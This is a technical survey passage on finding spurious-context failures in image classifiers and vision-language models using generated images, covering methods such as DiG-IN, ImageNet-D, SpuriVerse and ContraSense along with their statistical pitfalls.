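Captions and attribute lists limit a search to what a person or model can put into words. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, instead used the classifier's output to steer Stable Diffusion directly. Their sampling method adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the finished image depends only on that noise and on the vectors that represent the prompt and the blank text. A program can therefore calculate how a small change in any of these would affect the classifier's score, and adjust them step by step, much as training adjusts a network's parameters.

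If the program simply maximised the score for "viaduct", it would mostly produce typical viaducts. To find failures, the researchers used two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and searched for pictures on which they disagree as much as possible about a label $y$:

$$\max_{\text{noise, text vectors}} \; p_f(y\mid x) - p_g(y\mid x) .$$

In one experiment, $f$ was CLIP, which matches pictures to class names, and $g$ was a ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet. The search produced pictures of a stone bridge that CLIP labelled "steel arch bridge", a waffle it labelled "waffle iron", and a spoon on a wooden table it labelled "wooden spoon". CLIP also labelled a picture combining the words "space bar" with a background of outer space as the keyboard key. These errors come from the wording of the class names, so testing a list of backgrounds and weather conditions would probably not have found them.

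Pictures made in this way can't show how often the classifier fails, because the program searched specifically for pictures that would cause a disagreement. The evidence that the bridge error matters comes from real photographs. CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge", and web photographs confirmed all four errors. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, whereas Wiles and colleagues needed only its answers.

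The same program can raise or lower a single internal feature of a classifier. When Augustin and colleagues raised one feature of a ResNet-50 in a photograph of a fiddler crab, more sand appeared, and when they lowered it, the sand disappeared. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, even though the crab itself hardly did. In a picture of a fireboat, changing the surface of the water was enough to produce the prediction "great white shark". The researchers later used the same kind of steering in DASH to find scenes in which vision-language models report objects that aren't there.

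Steering through the noise and the text vectors can change many things in a picture at once. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) changes one visual feature at a time to find which one is responsible for a failure. Its tool, Detect, uses a StyleGAN generator, as *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* does, but doesn't need a user to supply a list of attributes.

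The generator has 9,088 adjustable numbers, called channels, many of which each control a single feature, such as lighting or the height of the eyebrows. For a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, the program generates a face and calculates which channels affect the classifier's score most. This takes about six seconds, compared with 140 if it tries every channel in turn. The program then changes the most sensitive channels one by one and keeps those that lower the score by more than 40%. A vision-language model compares the pictures before and after each change, and the feature is classed as spurious if something other than the glasses changed, and relevant otherwise.

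Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers, both more than 99% accurate at detecting glasses. Of the 415 changes that had a large effect on the ResNet-50, 329 involved a relevant feature. For a vision transformer with a frozen, pretrained base, only 55 of 168 did, a difference that standard accuracy did not reveal. The ResNet-50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, and the transformer's included face width and lighting.

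The paper's summary score is the share of influential channels that are relevant, which is 0.65 for the ResNet-50 and 0.41 for the transformer. These scores are less reliable than the counts of changes because the channel totals in the table don't match. It lists 94 selected channels for the ResNet-50 and 60 for the transformer, but the relevant and spurious channels add up to 104 and 95, perhaps because some channels count as both.

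Sorting features into relevant and spurious is also partly a matter of judgement. The researchers counted frame style as spurious because a person with different frames is still wearing glasses, even though frame style is a property of the glasses rather than the scene. For dog breeds, they skipped the sorting step because a general vision-language model can't reliably tell whether a change to the animal has altered its breed.

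### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

A language model can also run the whole investigation. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a vision model to study and an object, such as a vase. Claude could look up the dataset images that scored highest for that object, generate and edit pictures, and have the vision model score them. It proposed an attribute that might raise the score, tested it, and revised its hypothesis until it reached a conclusion, for example that the vision model relies on flowers to recognise a vase. LANCE also uses a language model to propose changes, but it doesn't revise its proposals based on the results.

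The agent then has to check its conclusion. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures. Both sets show the object, but only one includes the attribute. If the vision model's average scores for the two sets are too close, the agent examines the pictures and starts another round. In one case, the agent had concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. In the check, scores were highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent changed its hypothesis. Most investigations took two to four rounds, and the limit was ten.

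Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies in 18 categories, including the object's colour and material, the background, and the age or gender of the person using the object. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the planted attribute, and a rule lowers the score when the attribute is missing. Because the dependencies are set by this rule rather than learned from skewed data, the correct answer is certain, but they are probably tidier than those a classifier picks up in training.

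The agent's descriptions generally predicted the models' scores better with each round, and they beat those of three alternatives that don't check and revise their conclusions. The advantage was modest by another measure. When GPT-4 was given the true dependency, it chose the agent's description over an alternative's in 59% to 62% of cases for strong dependencies, where 50% would mean no preference.

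Dependencies on two attributes were harder to identify. For five models that needed both attributes, such as a bench being wooden and being on a beach, the agent identified both in 80% of cases. For five models that needed only one of the two, it identified both in 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These percentages are rough because there were so few models.

The agent also did worse on dependencies that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when a man is wearing the apron. Li and colleagues think the language model's existing assumptions are the likely reason. This seriously limits a method meant to find failures nobody has guessed, because its guesses come from a model trained largely on what people have written.

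The agent concluded that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also concluded that YOLOv8, a model that finds objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These conclusions describe differences in scores, and the paper gives no error rates for them. A lower score for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk matters in practice only if it makes the detector miss that person.

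### What a search can rule out

A search can show that a failure exists, as long as someone measures the failure again on new pictures. A search tries many options and picks out the worst, so some of the failures it finds will be due to chance, as in the dog-and-cat grid. If a search tested 1,230 combinations with 16 pictures each, and the true failure rate were 5% for all of them, about nine would show a rate of 25% or more by chance. Metzen and colleagues guarded against this by using 400 or 1,000 pictures to measure the failure rates they reported.

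No search can show that all failures have been found. Wiles and colleagues say so about their own method, and add that meaningful guarantees would be possible if the generator matched the true distribution of images. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the average. If a classifier labels all of $N$ randomly generated dogs correctly, the upper limit of a 95% interval for its failure rate is

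$$1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

or 0.03% for 10,000 pictures. But the average gives rare contexts very little weight. A context that makes up one picture in 10,000 could cause an error every time and still add only 0.01 percentage points to the average. There is also a 37% chance that it wouldn't appear in the 10,000 pictures at all. Naming contexts in the prompts solves this for the contexts on the list, since the tester decides how many pictures each one gets, but it does nothing for the contexts that are missing from it.

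Planted failures give some idea of how much a search misses. The agent's 20% success rate on models with two alternative cues suggests that a search that finds one shortcut may well miss another, and a real classifier can have many more than two.

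## Which changes of background, style and nearby objects cause errors?

A search finds the worst case it can, but it doesn't show which kinds of change usually do harm. To compare them, a tester has to apply many changes to the same labels and test many models on the results. Vendrow and colleagues did this for ImageNet\* with 23 changes, which they call shifts:

- the place: in grass, on a beach, in a forest, in water, on a road, on rocks or in snow
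- the weather: rain or fog
- the light: bright sunlight, dusk, night or studio lighting
- the object's colour: blue, green, red, yellow or orange
- a companion: a person or a flower
- the style: oil painting, pencil sketch or embroidery

### Average loss and slope

Two numbers describe each shift. The average loss is the drop in accuracy from pictures with no added context to pictures with the shift, averaged over all the models. The slope measures how much of its advantage a more accurate model keeps under the shift. To calculate it, the researchers plot one point per model, with its accuracy $a$ on the plain pictures on one axis and its accuracy $b$ under the shift on the other, and fit a straight line:

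$$b \approx \text{intercept} + \text{slope}\times a .$$

An invented example with two models shows why both numbers are useful.

| | Plain pictures | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 80% | 76% |
| **Average loss** | | **10 points** | **10 points** |
| **Slope** | | **1.0** | **0.2** |

Both shifts lower the models' scores by ten points on average. The stronger model keeps its ten-point lead under shift A, but its lead shrinks to two points under shift B. Improving the weaker model to match the stronger one would therefore add only two points under shift B.

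The "in the water" and "studio lighting" shifts, for example, had similar average losses, but the slope was higher for water. In general, slopes were lowest for lighting and highest for backgrounds, with the object's colour in between. The paper plots the values for individual shifts but doesn't list them.

Vendrow and colleagues don't explain the low slopes for lighting. Poor light may hide details of the object itself. If a stronger model does better because it recognizes the pattern of a dog's fur, it would lose that advantage at dusk, but not on a beach, where the fur is still clearly visible. This would not explain the result for studio lighting, which usually shows an object very well. That prompt probably also adds a plain backdrop, so it may change more than the light.

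Faulty pictures would lower a slope too. If the object is unrecognisable in a fifth of the pictures under a shift, every model fails on that fifth, and one model's ten-point lead over another shrinks to eight points. But faulty pictures also raise the average loss, so they can't by themselves explain why two shifts have similar losses but different slopes.

Small differences between shifts mean little, because the CLIP filter removed a much larger share of pictures for some shifts than for others (10% for bright sunlight but 59% for orange objects).

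Changes of style vary greatly in size. Pencil sketch and embroidery were so far from the other 21 shifts, in both average loss and slope, that the paper plots them separately. Oil painting, also a change of style, was among the other 21. An oil painting usually keeps an object's colours and shading, whereas a black-and-white sketch has no colour and little surface detail, and embroidery replaces the surface with thread.

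### Backgrounds, textures and materials

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared changes to an object's surroundings with changes to its surface. The researchers paired each of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, one at a time, and used Stable Diffusion to generate the images. The 61,811 combinations included a backpack in a wheat field, a knitted backpack and a leather backpack.

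Most of these pictures were easy for a large version of CLIP, which labelled 95.8% of the background pictures, 94.0% of the texture pictures and 93.8% of the material pictures correctly, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet's photographs. Its error rate was more than 40% higher when the texture or material changed than when the background did. Nobody had checked the pictures at this stage, so some of the errors may have been the generator's rather than CLIP's.

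To make the test harder, the researchers kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong, which lowers every score in the table below. Graduate students then removed faulty pictures, and 679 crowd workers checked the rest, with 91% agreement. A picture could stay if its main object was recognisable, or if someone could use that object as the labelled thing. The final set has 3,764 pictures with new backgrounds, 498 with new textures and 573 with new materials. The table shows the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly, and none of these models was used in the selection.

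| Model | ImageNet photographs | New background | New texture | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 29.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.8 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 54.1 |

The last three are chat models, which had the much easier task of choosing between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP had scored highest, so random guessing would score 50%. MiniGPT-4's drop of 17 points is therefore not comparable with ResNet-101's drop of 55. LLaVA-NeXT did no better than random guessing on new textures. An older LLaVA model scored 36% on new materials, so it chose CLIP's wrong label more often than the correct one.

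The hardest kind of change differed between models. ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet, did worst on backgrounds, while the LLaVA models did worst on textures and materials. More training data seemed to help most with backgrounds. A ConvNeXt pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22K dataset did better on all three kinds of picture, but especially on new backgrounds. Replacing a plain vision transformer with a newer design helped only with backgrounds.

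Many of the wrong answers fit the new scene. CLIP labelled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket" and a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". When the researchers used CLIP to find the most similar ImageNet photographs, some had a similar background and others showed objects that usually go with that background. In these cases, the background made the object harder to see and also led CLIP to the wrong label.

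### Texture or shape?

Classifiers can fail on pictures of a knitted backpack or an embroidered dog, even though these objects keep their usual outlines. For several years, the usual explanation was that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by texture, whereas people recognise them by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture...*, a 2018 paper by Robert Geirhos (who later led the work on shortcut learning) and colleagues, made this idea popular.

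The test in that paper uses pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. To make them, a program adjusts the pixels of a picture until a pretrained network responds to it in two required ways. The responses at each position have to match those for the cat photograph, which preserves the layout. Their overall statistics have to match those for the elephant photograph. If $F_{ip}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $p$, these statistics are

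$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}\,F_{jp} .$$

The sum shows which features tend to occur together, but not where they occur, so it describes a surface without describing an outline.

The original set has 1,280 such pictures, covering 16 broad classes. If a model names the shape's class $n_s$ times and the texture's class $n_t$ times, its shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, ignoring all other answers. People mostly chose the shape, while convolutional networks mostly chose the texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the texture in 77% of the answers that counted.

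Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design favoured this result. The "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline, and there is more of it in the picture because it covers the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have led them to look for shapes.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the pictures are also hard to read. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people disagree this much about which texture a picture shows, it's unclear what a model's answer means.

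Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias score. A model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%, although it rarely recognises either. In practice, training a network to withstand tiny pixel changes raises its shape bias on the old test, but on Kim and colleagues' test it made the network no better at using either cue.

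Restricting the labels also has a large effect. The old test considers only a preselected set of labels, not all 1,000 that the network can output. With that restriction, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. With all labels allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. Calculated from these averages, texture's share of the shape and texture answers was 60% in the restricted test and 84% in the full one. The critics are right that the restriction changes the result, but surprisingly, it makes the texture bias look smaller.

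Both groups replaced the conflict with a different measurement. Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. They disturbed shape by cutting each picture into square tiles and shuffling them. Using nine large tiles breaks up the overall outline, and using 36 small ones also breaks up parts such as an eye or a wheel. To weaken texture, they smoothed the picture while keeping its main edges. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model kept, with results from 20 people for comparison.

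| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Surface smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the small parts were broken up, so the researchers conclude that it depends mainly on local shape. However, the treatments weren't equally strong: by the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half of the fine detail, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the edge structure. Comparing two columns therefore doesn't fairly show which cue matters more. Comparing models within a column is safer. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy the same ResNet-50 kept after the 36-tile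 shuffle, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bias of convolutional networks.

Which change causes more errors also depends on the task. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the cats and dogs of Oxford-IIIT Pet, shuffling caused the most errors and smoothing very few, so the network could classify the animals without much of the fur's fine detail. Smoothing caused many more errors in networks trained on aerial photographs, in which fields and housing are largely patterns.

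Kim and colleagues instead show each cue alone. They chose ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries, and prepared 300 pictures of each. If the correct label is in place $r_i$ when the model ranks all its labels for picture $i$, the model's sensitivity to the cue is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i} .$$

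A correct label in first place counts 1, in second place 0.5 and in hundredth place 0.01. On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture share of 0.49, so it showed no preference. That result depends partly on the choice of classes, since the researchers tried to make shape and texture about equally recognisable. The pictures also never contain conflicting shape and texture cues, so the test shows which cues a model can use, not which it would follow in a picture that contains both. Models with better ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to each cue.

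Language may encourage the use of shape. CLIP was the closest to people in the shuffling and smoothing tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary vision models still rely on texture in a new set of pictures whose shape and texture conflict, while models trained with language guidance rely more on shape. This study keeps the cue-conflict design, so some of the same objections may apply. But language can't be necessary, because Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

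Given these results, a network that scores poorly on sketches or embroidery may be relying on local shape rather than texture. A sketch removes an animal's fur, but it also redraws the small contours around the eyes and ears. Training a network to rely less on texture also doesn't reliably help with unusual pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred photographs classified 8.8% of the ImageNet-D pictures correctly, compared with 10.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

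### Misleading objects nearby

Only two of the 23 ImageNet\* shifts add a nearby object, and none of ImageNet-D's do. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence, from vision-language models trained on large, varied web collections. These models have seen far more contexts than a classifier trained only on ImageNet, so one might expect them to depend less on any single nearby object.

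The researchers started from real errors and narrowed them down in stages:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then reviewed these errors and named the cues that might have caused them. This left 1,717 cases. The prompt told it that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation", and people later rejected 89% of the cases it had accepted, leaving 194.
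3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading cue and one without. If the question was about the weather, for example, both scenes might be sunny, but only one would include an umbrella.
4. Stable Diffusion drew ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 correlations.

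The generated pairs are the best part of the design, but ten pictures with the cue and ten without are very few. If a model were right half the time with or without the cue, the accuracy gap would still reach 30 points by chance in about 13% of cases. With three models to choose from, the probability that at least one reaches that gap could be as high as a third. Most of the 194 cases passed, so chance can't explain the whole result, but it probably explains some of the 124 correlations.

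In 41 of the 124, the misleading cue was an object that often accompanies the wrong answer, like the huskies in the dog-sled example. A model might say that a person walking with ski poles is skiing, for instance. In another 46, the model's answer was based on the most eye-catching thing in the picture instead of what the question was about. The misleading cues in the remaining 37 included backgrounds, such as a lake that made a dry person seem wet, as well as materials, lookalikes and the positions of people's limbs. Nearby objects therefore seem to mislead these models at least as often as backgrounds do, though these proportions also depend on what the original benchmarks asked.

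The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 15 models. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
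| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |

GPT-4o's score of 15% on the original photographs was expected, because the researchers chose photographs it had got wrong. But all the other models also did worse than guessing, which suggests that the same cues mislead models from different companies. o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, did best on the generated pictures but were still wrong about half the time. Paired pictures without the cue would be a better comparison than ordinary questions, but the published results for the 15 models don't cover them.

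Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the generated pictures from 43% to 58%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by two percentage points.

The researchers then fine-tuned two open models on about 70% of the correlations, used another 10% to choose the best version, and tested them on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with five random splits, each with about 25 test photographs. The figures below are average accuracies, in percent.

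| Fine-tuned on | Unseen correlations, Llama 3.2 11B | Unseen correlations, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original misleading photographs | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

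Fine-tuning on some misleading cues also helped a great deal with cues that were not in the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to ignore a dominant cue and attend to the whole scene. But the models may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer, since the answer that the cue suggests is always wrong in the generated training pictures. This new shortcut would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The losses of 14 to 17 points on those questions fit this explanation, although they also fit the researchers' view that the models had relied on useful correlations before. Adding ordinary questions to the training recovered about half of the loss.

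### Scenes that contradict expectations

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a test built from scenes that rarely or never occur. GPT-4.1 wrote captions that break an expectation in one or more of five ways: an object in an unlikely place, a strange colour or material, an absurd size, a physical impossibility, or a state that contradicts what the object is, such as a burning ice cube. FLUX.1-dev generated the pictures. Five people checked 18,000 candidates and kept 4,698 questions, which works out at 783 pictures with six questions each.

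The questions cover the kind of object, its colour, the number of objects, their relation to each other, whether an object is unusual, and what is strangest about the picture. The main score counts a picture only if the model answers all six questions correctly. People did so for 96.0% of the pictures. The researchers made a set of normal scenes for comparison.

| Model | Normal scenes | All strange scenes | Unlikely place | Strange colour or material | Contradictory state |
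|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 79.2 | 36.9 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92.0 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 43.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 52.1 | 55.3 | 52.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 58.9 | 45.5 |

An unlikely place was the easiest of the five violations for every model in the table, and a contradictory state was the hardest. Similarly, new backgrounds caused CLIP fewer errors than new surfaces on the unselected ImageNet-D pictures. Both results suggest that, for models trained on web data, unusual backgrounds often cause fewer errors than unusual objects.

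Because the score requires six correct answers, it exaggerates the difference in accuracy on individual questions between normal and strange scenes. If errors on the six questions were independent, GPT-4.1 would need to get about 97.5% of individual questions right to score 86.1%, and about 92% to score 60.0%.

The normal set also replaces the question about what is strangest with an easier one. When the researchers swapped the pictures for random noise, the models still averaged over 95% on that easier question, so they could usually answer it without seeing the picture. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it wrote the captions and questions, but it answered only 45% correctly on a hand-picked subset of questions aimed directly at the strange part of a picture.

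The newest models in SpuriVerse and ContraSense date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are not a guide to how often current models fail. In DO-Bench, the somewhat newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still overlooked some out-of-place objects.

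## Is the scene or the image generator to blame for an error?

When Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. This looks like an extreme context shortcut, in which the grass keeps the classifier from recognising the plates.

They then generated the pictures again with ImageNet\*, whose learned word for "plate" produces plates with food on them, as is usual in the dataset. The classifier recognised 75% of the plates in the grass, compared with 90% without an added context. Grass therefore lowered accuracy by 15 points, far too little to explain the score of 2%. Almost all of Stable Diffusion's plates had been empty, so the researchers also generated empty plates with ImageNet\*, and accuracy fell to 6%.

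| | No added context | In the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Plates as in ImageNet, usually with food | 90% | 75% |
| Empty plates | 6% | 2% (plain Stable Diffusion) |

As a further check, they photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass. They print the classifier's prediction under each photograph but give no error rates, so the photographs support the explanation but don't show how large the effect is.

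The classifier relies on food to recognise plates, which is a serious weakness. The first test detected this weakness but suggested the wrong cause. A developer who believed the result might have collected hundreds of photographs of picnics, and the classifier would still have failed on empty plates.

A baseline from the same generator would have revealed the problem early. In further examples with plates and stages, Vendrow and colleagues found that accuracy was low on images prompted with the plain class name, whatever change the prompt requested. If accuracy is already close to zero on plates without grass, something other than grass must be causing errors. But such a low baseline can't be used to measure the effect of grass, because accuracy can barely fall further.

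### Pictures of the wrong object

A classifier can seem to make an error when the image generator has drawn the wrong object. Wiles and colleagues measured how often Imagen does this by generating ten pictures for each of 200 ImageNet labels. In 3.95% of the 2,000 pictures, the labelled object was missing or wrong. In 1.45%, the picture showed something from a different family in WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns behind ImageNet's labels. For example, Imagen sometimes drew a maraca instead of an ocarina. The 1.45% figure is more relevant to their search for classifier failures, because that search ignored confusions within a family.

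An error rate of 1.45% sounds harmless, but the classifier's own failure rates on generated cats, flies and crayfish were only 0.11% to 0.93%. Suppose the generator draws the wrong object in a share $g$ of pictures, all of which count as failures, and the classifier fails on a share $f$ of the correct pictures. The generator is then responsible for this share of the recorded failures:

$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)f} .$$

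If $g$ is 1% and $f$ is 20%, the generator causes about 5% of the failures. If $f$ is 0.5%, the generator causes two thirds of them. Measuring a low failure rate therefore requires a much more reliable generator than measuring a high one. Imagen must have drawn Persian cats more reliably than it drew the average label, since pictures of something else would have pushed the failure rate above 0.11%.

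A constant rate of wrong pictures mostly cancels out when a tester subtracts the baseline, but a rate that depends on the scene can bias the result. If the generator draws the wrong object in 1% of plain pictures but 10% of pictures with an unusual scene, even a perfect classifier will show a nine-point gap. Asking for a second object can raise the error rate in this way. When Wiles and colleagues prompted Imagen for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one picture showed the lemon but no saltshaker. Ambiguous names also cause errors, since a "walking stick" can be a cane or an insect. Adding the category to the prompt, as in "fly (insect)", helps with those.

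It is better to check the classifier's failures and a similar number of pictures it got right than a random sample of all the pictures. If 2% of the pictures are failures, a random sample of 50 will contain about one. The successes need checking too, because a picture of an empty lawn, generated from a prompt for a dog, counts as a success if the classifier labels it "dog". Whoever judges the pictures shouldn't see the classifier's answers, because they could influence borderline decisions.

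### Odd variants, typical examples and missing concepts

A generated picture can show the right object and still misrepresent how that object usually looks. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 images of crayfish generated by Imagen and found a blue crayfish in nine of them. By the estimate they cite, about one in 10,000 crayfish in nature is blue.

If $q_v$ is the share of generated pictures that show variant $v$, $p_v$ is its share in the world, and $f_v$ is the classifier's failure rate on it, then

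$$\text{measured rate} = \sum_v q_v f_v, \qquad \text{real rate} = \sum_v p_v f_v .$$

If a classifier failed on half of all blue crayfish and 1% of the others, its measured failure rate would be 5.4%, but its real one would be 1.0%. A tester who knows the real share of each variant can correct for this by weighting the variants to match. In the actual test, blue crayfish can't have raised the measured rate much, because the classifier failed on only 0.93% of all the generated crayfish. Even if every failure had been on a blue crayfish, it would have failed on only about a tenth of the blue ones.

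The opposite bias, where generated images are too easy to classify, is probably more common. Imagen's Persian cats, for instance, were much easier to classify than photographed ones. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this, because an animal that fills the frame and faces the camera is easy to recognise on any background. Classifiers depend more on context when the animal is half-hidden. A test with only clear animals can therefore show a small gap even for a classifier that relies heavily on context.

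Newer generators may make this worse. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) studies generated pictures as training data. The researchers trained classifiers on pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from thirteen openly available generators, released between 2022 and 2025, and tested them on real photographs. They also did the reverse, and a classifier trained on photographs was increasingly accurate on pictures from newer generators.

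To find out why, they measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated picture close to them in CLIP's feature space. Several newer generators had low coverage when the prompt was only the class name, and their pictures clustered around a few typical looks. Prompting with two- or three-sentence captions written from real photographs raised coverage considerably. Before changing the scene, a tester can likewise write prompts that describe the pose, the framing and the other objects, and vary these details.

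Longer captions did little to improve fine detail. The generated pictures resembled photographs much more closely in overall structure than in texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues traced part of the loss to the step that compresses a picture and expands it again. They put real photographs through this step in Stable Diffusion 1.5, without generating anything new, then trained a classifier on the results and tested it on untouched photographs. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. When the classifier saw only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. So a classifier that recognises dogs by their fur could fail on a generated dog because the fur is wrong, even though the shape and pose are convincing.

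Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 almost never produce a bird feeder, even when the prompt asks for one, so they are poorly suited to testing whether a classifier sees hummingbirds at empty feeders. Other scenes, like the Persian cats in snow, seldom appear unless the prompt names them. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which one of ImageNet's training photographs shows.

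The tester should report a context with very few usable pictures as untested rather than passed, and look for photographs instead.

### Selected failures and chance findings

A collection made up only of pictures that a classifier got wrong cannot show how often the classifier fails. Wiles and colleagues built one such collection from a ResNet-50's errors, and a retrained copy failed on 78% of it. They got a similar result (77%) with a collection built from a vision transformer's errors. These percentages measure how many of the original's errors a copy shares. If a network and its copy each failed on 2% of all generated pictures and had 78% of those failures in common, the copy would score 22% on the collection but 98% on all the pictures.

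Selection also makes comparisons between models unfair, because similar networks make similar errors. Large models pretrained on more data failed on 39% to 53% of the pictures the ResNet-50 got wrong, and on 50% to 61% of those the transformer got wrong. Some of the gap between models may only reflect which network was used to select the pictures. ImageNet-D, which kept only pictures that four models all got wrong, has the same problem. The remedy is to publish the failure rate before selection, or at least the number of pictures discarded.

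Testing many contexts creates a related problem even if nobody discards any pictures. Suppose a tester compares 23 contexts with a baseline and accepts any gap that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If no context has any effect and the comparisons are independent, the probability of accepting at least one of them is still

$$1 - 0.95^{23} \approx 0.69 .$$

One solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.2% here. Another, useful after any search, is to run a second round on new pictures. The second round also gives a fairer estimate of the gap's size, because the largest gap in a first round is usually partly due to luck.

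Wiles and colleagues reported significance tests for only two of their 39 pairs of labels, flies mistaken for bees and crayfish mistaken for chain-link fences. They repeated each measurement ten times and obtained p-values of 0.00015 and 0.00006. Both are below the Bonferroni threshold for all 39 pairs, which is about 0.0013.

Repeating the test with new pictures from the same generator protects only against chance. If Stable Diffusion leaves nearly every plate empty in the first round, it will do so in the second too, and the false explanation that the scene caused the error will look even more certain.

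### Other generators and photographs

Wiles and colleagues therefore repeated the fly and crayfish tests with 30 DALL·E 2 pictures for each prompt and 30 photographs from Google Image Search for each query. The table shows how many images in each set of 30 the classifier gave the wrong label being tested.

| Source | Fly called "bee" | Fly on a flower called "bee" | Crayfish called "chain-link fence" | Crayfish in a net called "chain-link fence" |
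|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Google Image Search | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

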